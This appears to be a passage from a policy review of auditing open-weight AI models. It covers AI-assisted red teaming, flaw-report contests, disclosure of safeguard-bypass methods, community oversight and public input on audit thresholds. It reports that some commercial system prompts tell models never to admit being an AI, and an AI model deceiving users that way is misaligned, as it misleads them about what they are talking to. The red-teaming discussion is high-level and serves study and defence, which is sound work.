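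The average success rate rose from 4.0 percent without help to 14.2 percent with it. The students also tried a wider range of strategies, 3.3 each on average instead of 2.5. They may have learned from the suggestions, because the attacks they wrote themselves succeeded 12.9 percent of the time when they had help and 4.4 percent when they didn't. But some found the suggestions limiting, and six said they had begun to write attacks in the same style.

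AI help was more troubling when students judged the results. The program that looked for failures flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, although the researchers counted only 51 successful attacks. The two figures measure slightly different things, since an attack succeeds only if it produces the failure it was aimed at. Even so, the difference suggests that the program flagged far too much, as some students complained. Yet in 264 of the 275 cases, the student recorded the same kind of failure as the program. Students also submitted 150 of the 160 reports that the AI could draft unchanged.

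This undermines the main reason for asking a crowd, which is that a hundred independent reports of a problem are strong evidence. If a hundred people approve drafts written by one program, the result may be little more than one opinion. In this study the helpers and the shopping assistant belonged to the same family of models, so they may have shared blind spots. It would be safer to let AI suggest attacks and tidy up the writing, but have people record their verdicts before they see the program's. Park and colleagues compared full help with none, so their experiment can't show how well this would work.

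### Flaw reports and who can act on them

Whatever the method, someone has to report what went wrong to a person who can act on it. The people in industry whom Deng and colleagues interviewed wanted a report to state what the user saw, why it was harmful and to whom. For an open-weight model, the report should also give the exact file and setup.

*To Err is AI* (2024) describes a large trial of flaw reports at DEF CON 2024. The organizers challenged the audience to find flaws in OLMo, a fully open language model, and told them they would fail. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports, and the organizers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. They gave little guidance in advance because they wanted unexpected ideas.

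The event borrowed its approach from computer security, where companies pay hackers for reports and promise not to have them prosecuted. It broadened the definition of a flaw to any unexpected behavior "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". A flaw report is therefore something like a small audit, since the tester compares the model with a stated standard. The definition also gives the developer a lot of influence over what counts as a flaw. If the documentation says that a model is meant only for research, a failure in a classroom may not count, even though nobody can stop teachers from downloading the model.

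Since no correction reaches every copy of an open-weight model, a flaw report may need to go to several places:

| Recipient | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|
| The original developer | Correct the next version and add a warning to the model card |
| A company that hosts the model | Add a filter or switch its customers to another version |
| The maker of a derivative model | Retrain or withdraw that copy |
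| The site that distributes the weights | Put a warning on the download page |
| An auditor or government agency | Repeat the test and reconsider an earlier finding |

Suppose someone using a fine-tuned copy of an open model gets dangerous medical advice. If the original model gives the same answer to the same question, its developer and everyone else who has built on it need to know. If the original answers safely, the fault probably came from the fine-tuning, and the report should go to whoever made the copy. An ordinary user may not be able to run this comparison, or even find out which model the copy came from, so a platform that accepted reports would need staff or volunteers to do it.

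None of these recipients can reach a person who runs a private copy. Publishing the report is the only way to warn that person, but it may also inform attackers. Which effect matters more depends on the flaw. If a model gives bad advice in one language, its users benefit from an immediate warning and criminals gain almost nothing. A new method for getting past safeguards is more useful to attackers because it will keep working on old copies. The hosting companies could protect their own customers if the tester gave them a few weeks' notice before publishing the details. Secrecy is less useful if fine-tuning could already remove the safeguard easily.

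### What carries over to open-weight models

In several of these studies, people used closed models inside finished products. A product's behavior depends partly on its system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds before the user types anything. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products in *AISPA* and found that about 40 percent contained at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. One instruction told the model never to admit that it was an AI. A user who reported this deception would be right about the product, but the same model might answer honestly without the instruction.

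Conversely, a harm can appear in a product but not in a test of the underlying model. Many chatbots now store information about their users and adapt to them. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that staged tests will miss some of the resulting harms because they rest on three faulty assumptions: that testers can define a harm without observing real use, that members of one demographic group experience it in the same way, and that it stays the same over time. For example, a user may at first enjoy recommendations for food from their own culture but later feel stereotyped by the chatbot. A tester who starts a new conversation for every question would miss this harm because each recommendation seems harmless on its own.

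Cha, who also worked on the Hawai'i study, makes this argument without an experiment, so it remains unclear how common such harms are. But the argument is particularly relevant to open weights, because a downloaded file holds no record of past conversations with a user. That memory is usually in the software that people add. An auditor who tests only the file can't observe a relationship that develops over months. Reports from people who use the finished product could provide some of the missing evidence, though Cha warns that collecting them can create extra work for minority users and reduce their privacy.

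The studies therefore differ in how much they can tell an auditor of open-weight models:

| Study or event | Model tested | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | Perspective API, a hosted service | The method, if the auditor can get ratings from many individuals |
| Deng and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.0, with open weights | The findings, for the same weights and settings |
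| Zhao and colleagues | ChatGPT and Gemini, both closed | Five kinds of failure to look for, but no evidence that a given open model has them |
| Ojewale and colleagues | ChatGPT, closed | The form, but not the failure rate |
| DEF CON 2024 | OLMo, fully open | The findings, which others can also compare with the training data |
| Gray Swan | 22 models, unnamed during the contest | Kinds of attack to try, but not the success rate |
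| OpenAI's contest | gpt-oss-20b, with open weights | The findings, for that version |
| Park and colleagues | A shopping assistant based on Gemini 2.5, closed | Probably the effects of AI help on testers, but not the success rates |

Outsiders can still repeat the tests of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and gpt-oss-20b on the same model files, but they can't do this for the ChatGPT conversations because OpenAI may have changed the model or its instructions since.

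### Whether communities keep watching a model

A contest lasts a few weeks, but people may use an open model for years. Supporters of open models sometimes expect a community to form around each one and keep checking it, as programmers do with open-source software. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, looked for such communities on Hugging Face. They collected the public discussions and proposed changes for about 1.12 million models between May 2022 and December 2024.

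Only 8.5 percent of the models had any discussion. On average, those models had about two participants each and 43 days of activity. Interest usually peaked soon after a release and fell sharply within about 50 days. Activity tended to decline more steeply for models that more people had discussed.

Choksi and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between models and ordinary software. A programmer who finds a mistake in open-source code can propose a corrected line that others can read and understand. Nobody can correct a model by reading its weights and changing a few, and retraining is expensive. Outsiders mostly improve the documentation, and developers have more reason to build a new model than to maintain an old one.

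Some groups stay together as they move from one new model release to the next. Choksi and colleagues call them nomadic communities, and their main example is people who use MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips. Such a group could run the same safety tests on every model it tries, which might be more useful than staying with one. But the comments that Choksi and colleagues read were often about getting a model to run at all, and a small number of people wrote most of them.

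A few models keep a lasting community. Geneformer, which biologists use to study how genes behave, is the most encouraging case. Its users asked for the code and original data to repeat the published results, the maintainer replied, and outsiders contributed substantial technical changes. They had professional reasons to care whether the model was right, and the model was open enough for them to investigate. Long discussions don't always involve such scrutiny. In two busy threads about Meta's Llama 3, people mainly complained that they could not get permission to download it.

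Sustained oversight therefore seems to be rare, at least on Hugging Face. Someone who reports a flaw three months after a release will often be posting on a page that almost nobody reads, even if thousands of people still use the model. The study did not cover GitHub, Reddit or Discord, where developers and users also talk, so these figures may understate the attention some models get. But someone who downloads a model from Hugging Face is unlikely to see a warning posted on Discord.

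## Whether the public should help set an audit's scope and thresholds

Someone who finds a flaw in a published model has usually had no say in what its auditors tested or how much risk its developer accepted. One argument for giving the public a say in these decisions is that its input makes an audit's findings more accurate or complete. A separate argument is that people exposed to a risk are entitled to help decide whether to accept it, even if they know nothing the auditors don't.

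Evidence that public input improves audits does little to support the argument that people should have a say in the risks they face, and the reverse is also true. The teachers in Hawai'i recognized failures that an outside expert would probably miss, which is a good reason to ask teachers what a model gets wrong. It doesn't show that they should decide when a model is too dangerous to publish. Even if public input never improved an audit, people could still object that a company had put them in danger without asking. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) notes that some organizers of public participation want to learn what participants know, others want a fair procedure, and others want to give power to people who have little of it.

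People can have a say in an audit's scope and thresholds without each having a veto over the model's release. If everyone exposed to a risk could block a release, nobody could publish a capable model, and the people who would have benefited from it would have had no say. The decision therefore has to be collective, and a legislature could make it for its voters. Congress has not yet done so, and developers such as OpenAI set their own thresholds.

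### The value judgments inside a threshold

A sample grid in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) helps show the difference between measurement and judgment. The grid is for deciding when the government should respond to the risk that someone uses a model to build a weapon. One axis is how much training the person would need, from a specialized doctorate down to that of an average adult. The other is how easily the person could get the materials.

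If only heavily regulated suppliers sell the materials, the grid recommends doing nothing when making the weapon takes at least a master's degree, and restricting the model when a bachelor's degree or serious hobby experience is enough. Scientists can estimate which degree a person would need, but they have no special knowledge of how many potential weapon-makers are too many, or of how much useful research a country should give up to have fewer.

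NTIA presents the grid only as an illustration and wants subject experts to maintain the real ones. That makes sense for the estimates but leaves the public out of deciding what to do with them. The same problem comes up when a developer sets a safety margin below a threshold to allow for attacks nobody has tried. A wider margin prevents more disasters but also blocks more harmless releases, and people can reasonably disagree about that trade-off.

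Value judgments also affect the scope. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked for the NTIA report but limited it to "dual-use foundation models", defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters. People were already using much smaller open models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. NTIA discussed these harms anyway and acknowledged that the definition limited its report. An auditor strictly following this definition would have missed one of the clearest existing harms from open models, and the victims could have pointed this out at the start.

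### Why people need a say before the release

Nobody can withdraw published weights, so objections raised after a release can affect only later releases. NTIA warns that proof of a serious risk may appear only after someone has released a model that poses it.

This argument supports consulting people early, but there is rarely time to consult them about each model. NTIA allowed about a month for comments on open weights and took about five months in all to produce its report. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks. A developer or regulator would therefore have to settle the thresholds with the public in advance, for whole classes of models, and then apply them to each release.

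### Objections and replies

The public can help set an audit's scope and thresholds if the work is divided between a public panel and experts. The panel can discuss who should be able to do what, as in NTIA's grid, while experts convert its answer into a test score and keep the questions private. Experts are needed because few people could design a tampering evaluation or say whether a score of 60 on a biology test is too high. Some of the material must stay secret because a list of dangerous questions and answers would help the people the test is meant to stop. The conversion is the weak point, since experts could loosen a threshold by choosing an easier test, so they should publish their reasons for choosing it. Keeping test questions secret doesn't justify keeping the criteria secret, yet the American review of frontier models has a classified test and a framework that the White House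 has kept private.

Another worry is that organized interests will dominate. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on American rulemaking in general. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, but later studies with more data found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, did have it. Mass letter-writing campaigns had little measurable effect.

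Tran and colleagues then examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Companies are therefore not overwhelming officials with research through public comments. But the number of citations doesn't measure influence, and companies can also lobby and testify. Individuals cited the fewest sources. The researchers had already excluded 10,452 very short submissions, about 80 percent of them from individuals, because earlier work suggested that such comments rarely have much substance. A regulator with limited time may also set very short comments aside.

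Choosing participants at random and paying them reduces this problem, because a company can't send more people to a panel that it doesn't select. The payment also responds to Suresh and colleagues' complaint that participation takes time and energy from people who may already be disadvantaged. But random selection gives more power to whoever writes the agenda and invites the experts, so the developer shouldn't do either of those jobs.

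Consultation can also provide cover for a decision already made, which Suresh and colleagues call participation-washing. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, and the study argues that they did so partly to protect the rules in court. Rejecting a comment can be reasonable, but it helps to publish an answer to each substantial suggestion, with a reason. METR came close to this when it listed its recommendations on OpenAI's gpt-oss study and what became of them. Such a list doesn't force a developer to listen, but publishing it before the weights are released gives others time to object.

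The hardest objection to answer is that when a model is downloaded all over the world, it isn't obvious which public to consult. Only four of the individuals who commented to NTIA came from outside the United States. For some harms, organizers can start with the people affected. Speakers of a language can say which failures in it matter, and women and teenagers, the main targets of fake sexual images, can say what protection they expect. But an engineered pandemic would threaten everyone, and no institution can represent the whole world. A national panel would be accepting part of that risk on behalf of people in other countries. That is a reason to invite some of them, and perhaps to set a stricter threshold, but neither step would make the panel legitimate everywhere.

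### The participatory ceiling and three layers

Suresh and colleagues think the problem extends beyond the choice of participants. They reviewed the main ways developers and researchers had involved outsiders in foundation models, including ratings of a model's answers, public votes on its rules, and red teaming. For each, they asked why the organizers wanted participation, who took part, what form it took, and what was at stake. They placed the answers on a scale from consultation, where people state their preferences, through inclusion and collaboration to ownership, where people shape the whole design.

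Almost everything Suresh and colleagues found was at the lower two levels. For example, the developer decides whether a red teamer's findings lead to changes. They call this limit the participatory ceiling and give two causes for it. First, the companies that control most foundation models have little incentive to share decisions, particularly when the law doesn't hold them liable for harm. Second, participation works best when people discuss a situation they know, but a foundation model is supposed to work in every situation. This would be a problem even if a charity or government built the model. A high school teacher can judge the risks of a tutoring program in a particular classroom, but has much less to go on when asked whether a model should put being respectful above conveying clear intentions.

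They propose three layers, borrowing their terms from carpentry:

- The **foundation** is the general-purpose model. People can take part here, but Suresh and colleagues don't think that is enough by itself.
- The **subfloor** is shared by everyone who uses the model in one field, such as medicine. It can include an adapted model, datasets, audits and rules, preferably owned by nonprofits, unions, local governments or community groups.
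- The **surface** is one particular use, such as a chatbot at a local clinic, where patients and staff can also decide not to use a model at all.

One of their examples is software that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes. A single clinic would have too few recordings to check how well the software understands every accent. At the subfloor, patient organizations could pool recordings from their communities, name the risks that worry them most, such as errors in maternal care, and design audits that every clinic could reuse. Each clinic and its patients would then decide whether to adopt the software and how patients could opt out.

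Open weights suit this plan because a group of patient organizations could adapt and test a downloaded model without the developer's permission. The case studies are hypothetical, however, so the plan is untested. A clinic can protect its patients from a model's mistakes by rejecting the model, but that won't stop a stranger from using the same weights to attack the clinic's computers. That danger depends on the developer's decision to publish the weights, which falls in the foundation layer, where Suresh and colleagues think the public has the least influence. Their layers are therefore a good guide to auditing ordinary use, but much less help in setting a threshold for misuse.

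### NTIA's consultation on open weights

The 2024 US consultation addressed that decision directly. Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to ask companies, academics, civil society and others about the risks and benefits of open weights and about possible rules. NTIA, the agency responsible, published its request in February with a deadline of March 27, and held two public events.

NTIA counted 332 written comments. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) removed duplicates and sorted the remaining 326 by type of sender. Individuals sent 241 of them, or 74 percent. The rest came from 30 companies, 25 think tanks and research groups, 17 nonprofits, 9 trade associations and 4 others.

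The large share of individuals is misleading because most of those who gave their names had a direct stake in the subject, such as computer scientists, engineers, artists or teachers. Few people commented simply as consumers. Aaronson blames this partly on weak publicity and on the request itself, which contained about 52 questions. Most people answered only one or two.

The comments were also a poor guide to public opinion. Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, a newsletter article by one of the commenters, based its headline on running all 332 submissions through Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Aaronson also thought most respondents favored open models, though with concerns. But she cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people that found 23 percent supported open-sourcing powerful models, 47 percent opposed it and 30 percent didn't know. The poll's question mentioned biological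 weapons, which may have alarmed people, but it also gave the case for openness. An agency that had treated the comments as a vote would probably have wrongly concluded that more people supported open-sourcing powerful models than opposed it.

One commenter, the Open Technology Institute (OTI, 2024), wanted common transparency and accountability rules for all foundation models, however open. IBM warned that evaluations would be severely limited without deep access, including access to the weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* reports that the benchmarking group MLCommons recommended standardized benchmarks and argued that open weights let auditors, regulators and users help develop those benchmarks. Another commenter, Anthony Barrett, wanted developers to stage their releases and publish weights only once they were confident they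 could manage the risks.

In July, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, because there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended encouraging audits and, where appropriate, requiring them. Most of the detail concerned closed models, whose abilities indicate what open models will soon be able to do. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models need testing before their weights are released, and it wanted the test results made public as far as possible.

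It is harder to find out what the comments changed:

| What commenters asked for | What NTIA did | Whether the comments caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge open models by their marginal risk | Based its whole analysis on marginal risk | Probably in part, since one endnote quotes 17 comments in favor |
| Apply accountability rules to open and closed models alike | Recommended audits and transparency for both | Unclear, as NTIA credits its own earlier report on AI accountability |
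| Give evaluators access to the weights | Agreed that most useful testing needs the weights, though they are not enough for the most thorough kind | Unclear, as NTIA again cites the earlier report |
| Require developers to stage their releases | Listed this as an option and cited Barrett, but did not recommend it | No change |

Even the first row is uncertain. During the consultation, CDO Magazine quoted the head of NTIA, Alan Davidson, as saying that the agency had "already learned" to focus on marginal risk. Davidson may have learned this from early comments or from the research that many commenters were citing. NTIA reached its main position on audits before it could have studied most of the comments on open weights, because it published its earlier report in March 2024, the month those comments were due.

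Aaronson concludes that commenting was like talking to a brick wall, and that the final report gave no details of the public's response. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had submitted a comment, thought the process had informed the report. Aaronson is too harsh on one point, because the report's endnotes quote dozens of comments by name. But the 17 quoted on marginal risk all came from companies, trade associations, research groups and advocacy organizations, including Meta and Microsoft. NTIA did not summarize what the 241 individuals had said or explain why it had turned down particular suggestions, so "brick wall" describes the individuals' experience better than the organizations'.

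### Asking a random sample

Random selection would have reached people who had never heard of the consultation. Aaronson reports that several governments, including those of France and Taiwan, have convened randomly selected assemblies on AI, but that the American government had not done so by April 2025. Companies and researchers have also convened such assemblies.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that designs ways for large groups to make decisions, asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to help write a language model's rules. Participants voted on proposed principles and could add their own. Anthropic trained a model to follow the principles that had broad agreement and compared it with a model trained on rules its researchers had written. The organizers found that the model trained on the public's principles was less biased and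 just as capable.

The project therefore has a measured effect on a model, which the NTIA consultation lacks. This supports the first argument for participation, that public input can improve the result. It offers less support for the second. Suresh and colleagues point out that participants had little say over whether to build the model, what data to train it on or whether to release it. Anthropic also dropped the principles on which people disagreed, such as whether a model should put the individual or the common good first. Leaving out disputed entries may be acceptable for a list of rules, but an audit still needs a threshold when people disagree about where to set it.

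Disagreement need not prevent an answer if the choices are in order. Suppose 1,000 people consider when the government should stop the release of models that could help someone build a weapon:

| Stop releases once the weapon could be made by | People choosing this | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a master's degree | 300 | 300 |
| Someone with a bachelor's degree | 400 | 700 |
| An average adult | 300 | 1,000 |

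No option has a majority, so a rule that kept only broadly supported statements would discard all three. But 700 people want releases to stop by the time a bachelor's degree is enough, and 700 don't want them to stop any earlier. The middle option is a reasonable threshold, although the minority who wanted a stricter one will bear a risk they rejected. The organizers should publish the whole distribution so officials can see how large that minority is.

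The value of such a vote depends on how well people understand the question. Baobao Zhang, a professor at Syracuse University, tried a slower method in 2023, an online assembly of 40 people from across the United States on the risks of AI. They were paid, heard from experts and discussed specific uses such as facial recognition and health records. Aaronson says that people who take part in such assemblies generally come away understanding AI and feeling listened to. But a foundation paid for this one and the government had no part in it, so no official had to respond.

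Small assemblies can also leave out some groups entirely. If a group makes up 2 percent of the population, the chance that a random panel of 40 includes none of its members is 0.98^40 ≈ 0.45. Organizers can reserve places for such groups, but they then have to decide which groups the model is most likely to harm, and that is part of the question they are asking the panel.

In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University brought together nearly 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss 56 proposals on online bullying and harassment. Participants questioned experts with competing views over a weekend. A matched group of similar size answered the same surveys without joining the discussions, so the organizers could measure how much the discussions changed people's minds. Meta made the final decisions and the subject was not AI risk, but the event shows that a large international panel is practical.

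### Public input at each stage of an audit

None of these exercises followed an audit from its scope to a release decision. The public can contribute at several of the five stages that Raji and colleagues set out, and the two arguments apply at different stages. During mapping, artifact collection and testing, people are useful mainly for what they know. Their claim to a say is strongest when the auditors set the scope and thresholds, and when someone decides whether to publish the weights. The thresholds should be set during scoping because a developer that already has the results can choose a limit its model meets.

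Public input is also useful only if someone has to answer it, preferably before the release.

| Stage | What public input could add | Who must answer it | What should stay confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Harms that experts overlooked, and a view on how much risk is acceptable | The auditor on scope, and the developer or regulator on thresholds, with reasons for each rejected suggestion | Detailed methods of attack, but not the criteria |
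| Mapping | Names of affected groups, and accounts of how people really use similar models | The auditor, who explains which groups took part and which did not | The identities of people who speak to the auditor privately |
| Artifact collection | Questions about missing documents, such as which languages the training data covers | The developer, who supplies each document or says why it can't | Personal data, security details and dangerous training documents |
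| Testing | Realistic questions, judgments of the answers, and flaw reports from a staged release | The auditor, who repeats serious reports and publishes the results | Dangerous questions and answers, and new ways past safeguards |
| Reflection | A check on whether the proposed repairs deal with the harms that people raised | The developer, who says what it will fix before release and what it will leave | Details of flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
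| Release decision | A panel's view on whether the remaining risk is acceptable under thresholds set earlier | Whoever can stop the release, whether the company's leaders or a regulator | Technical details that would help an attacker, but not the decision or the reasons for it |
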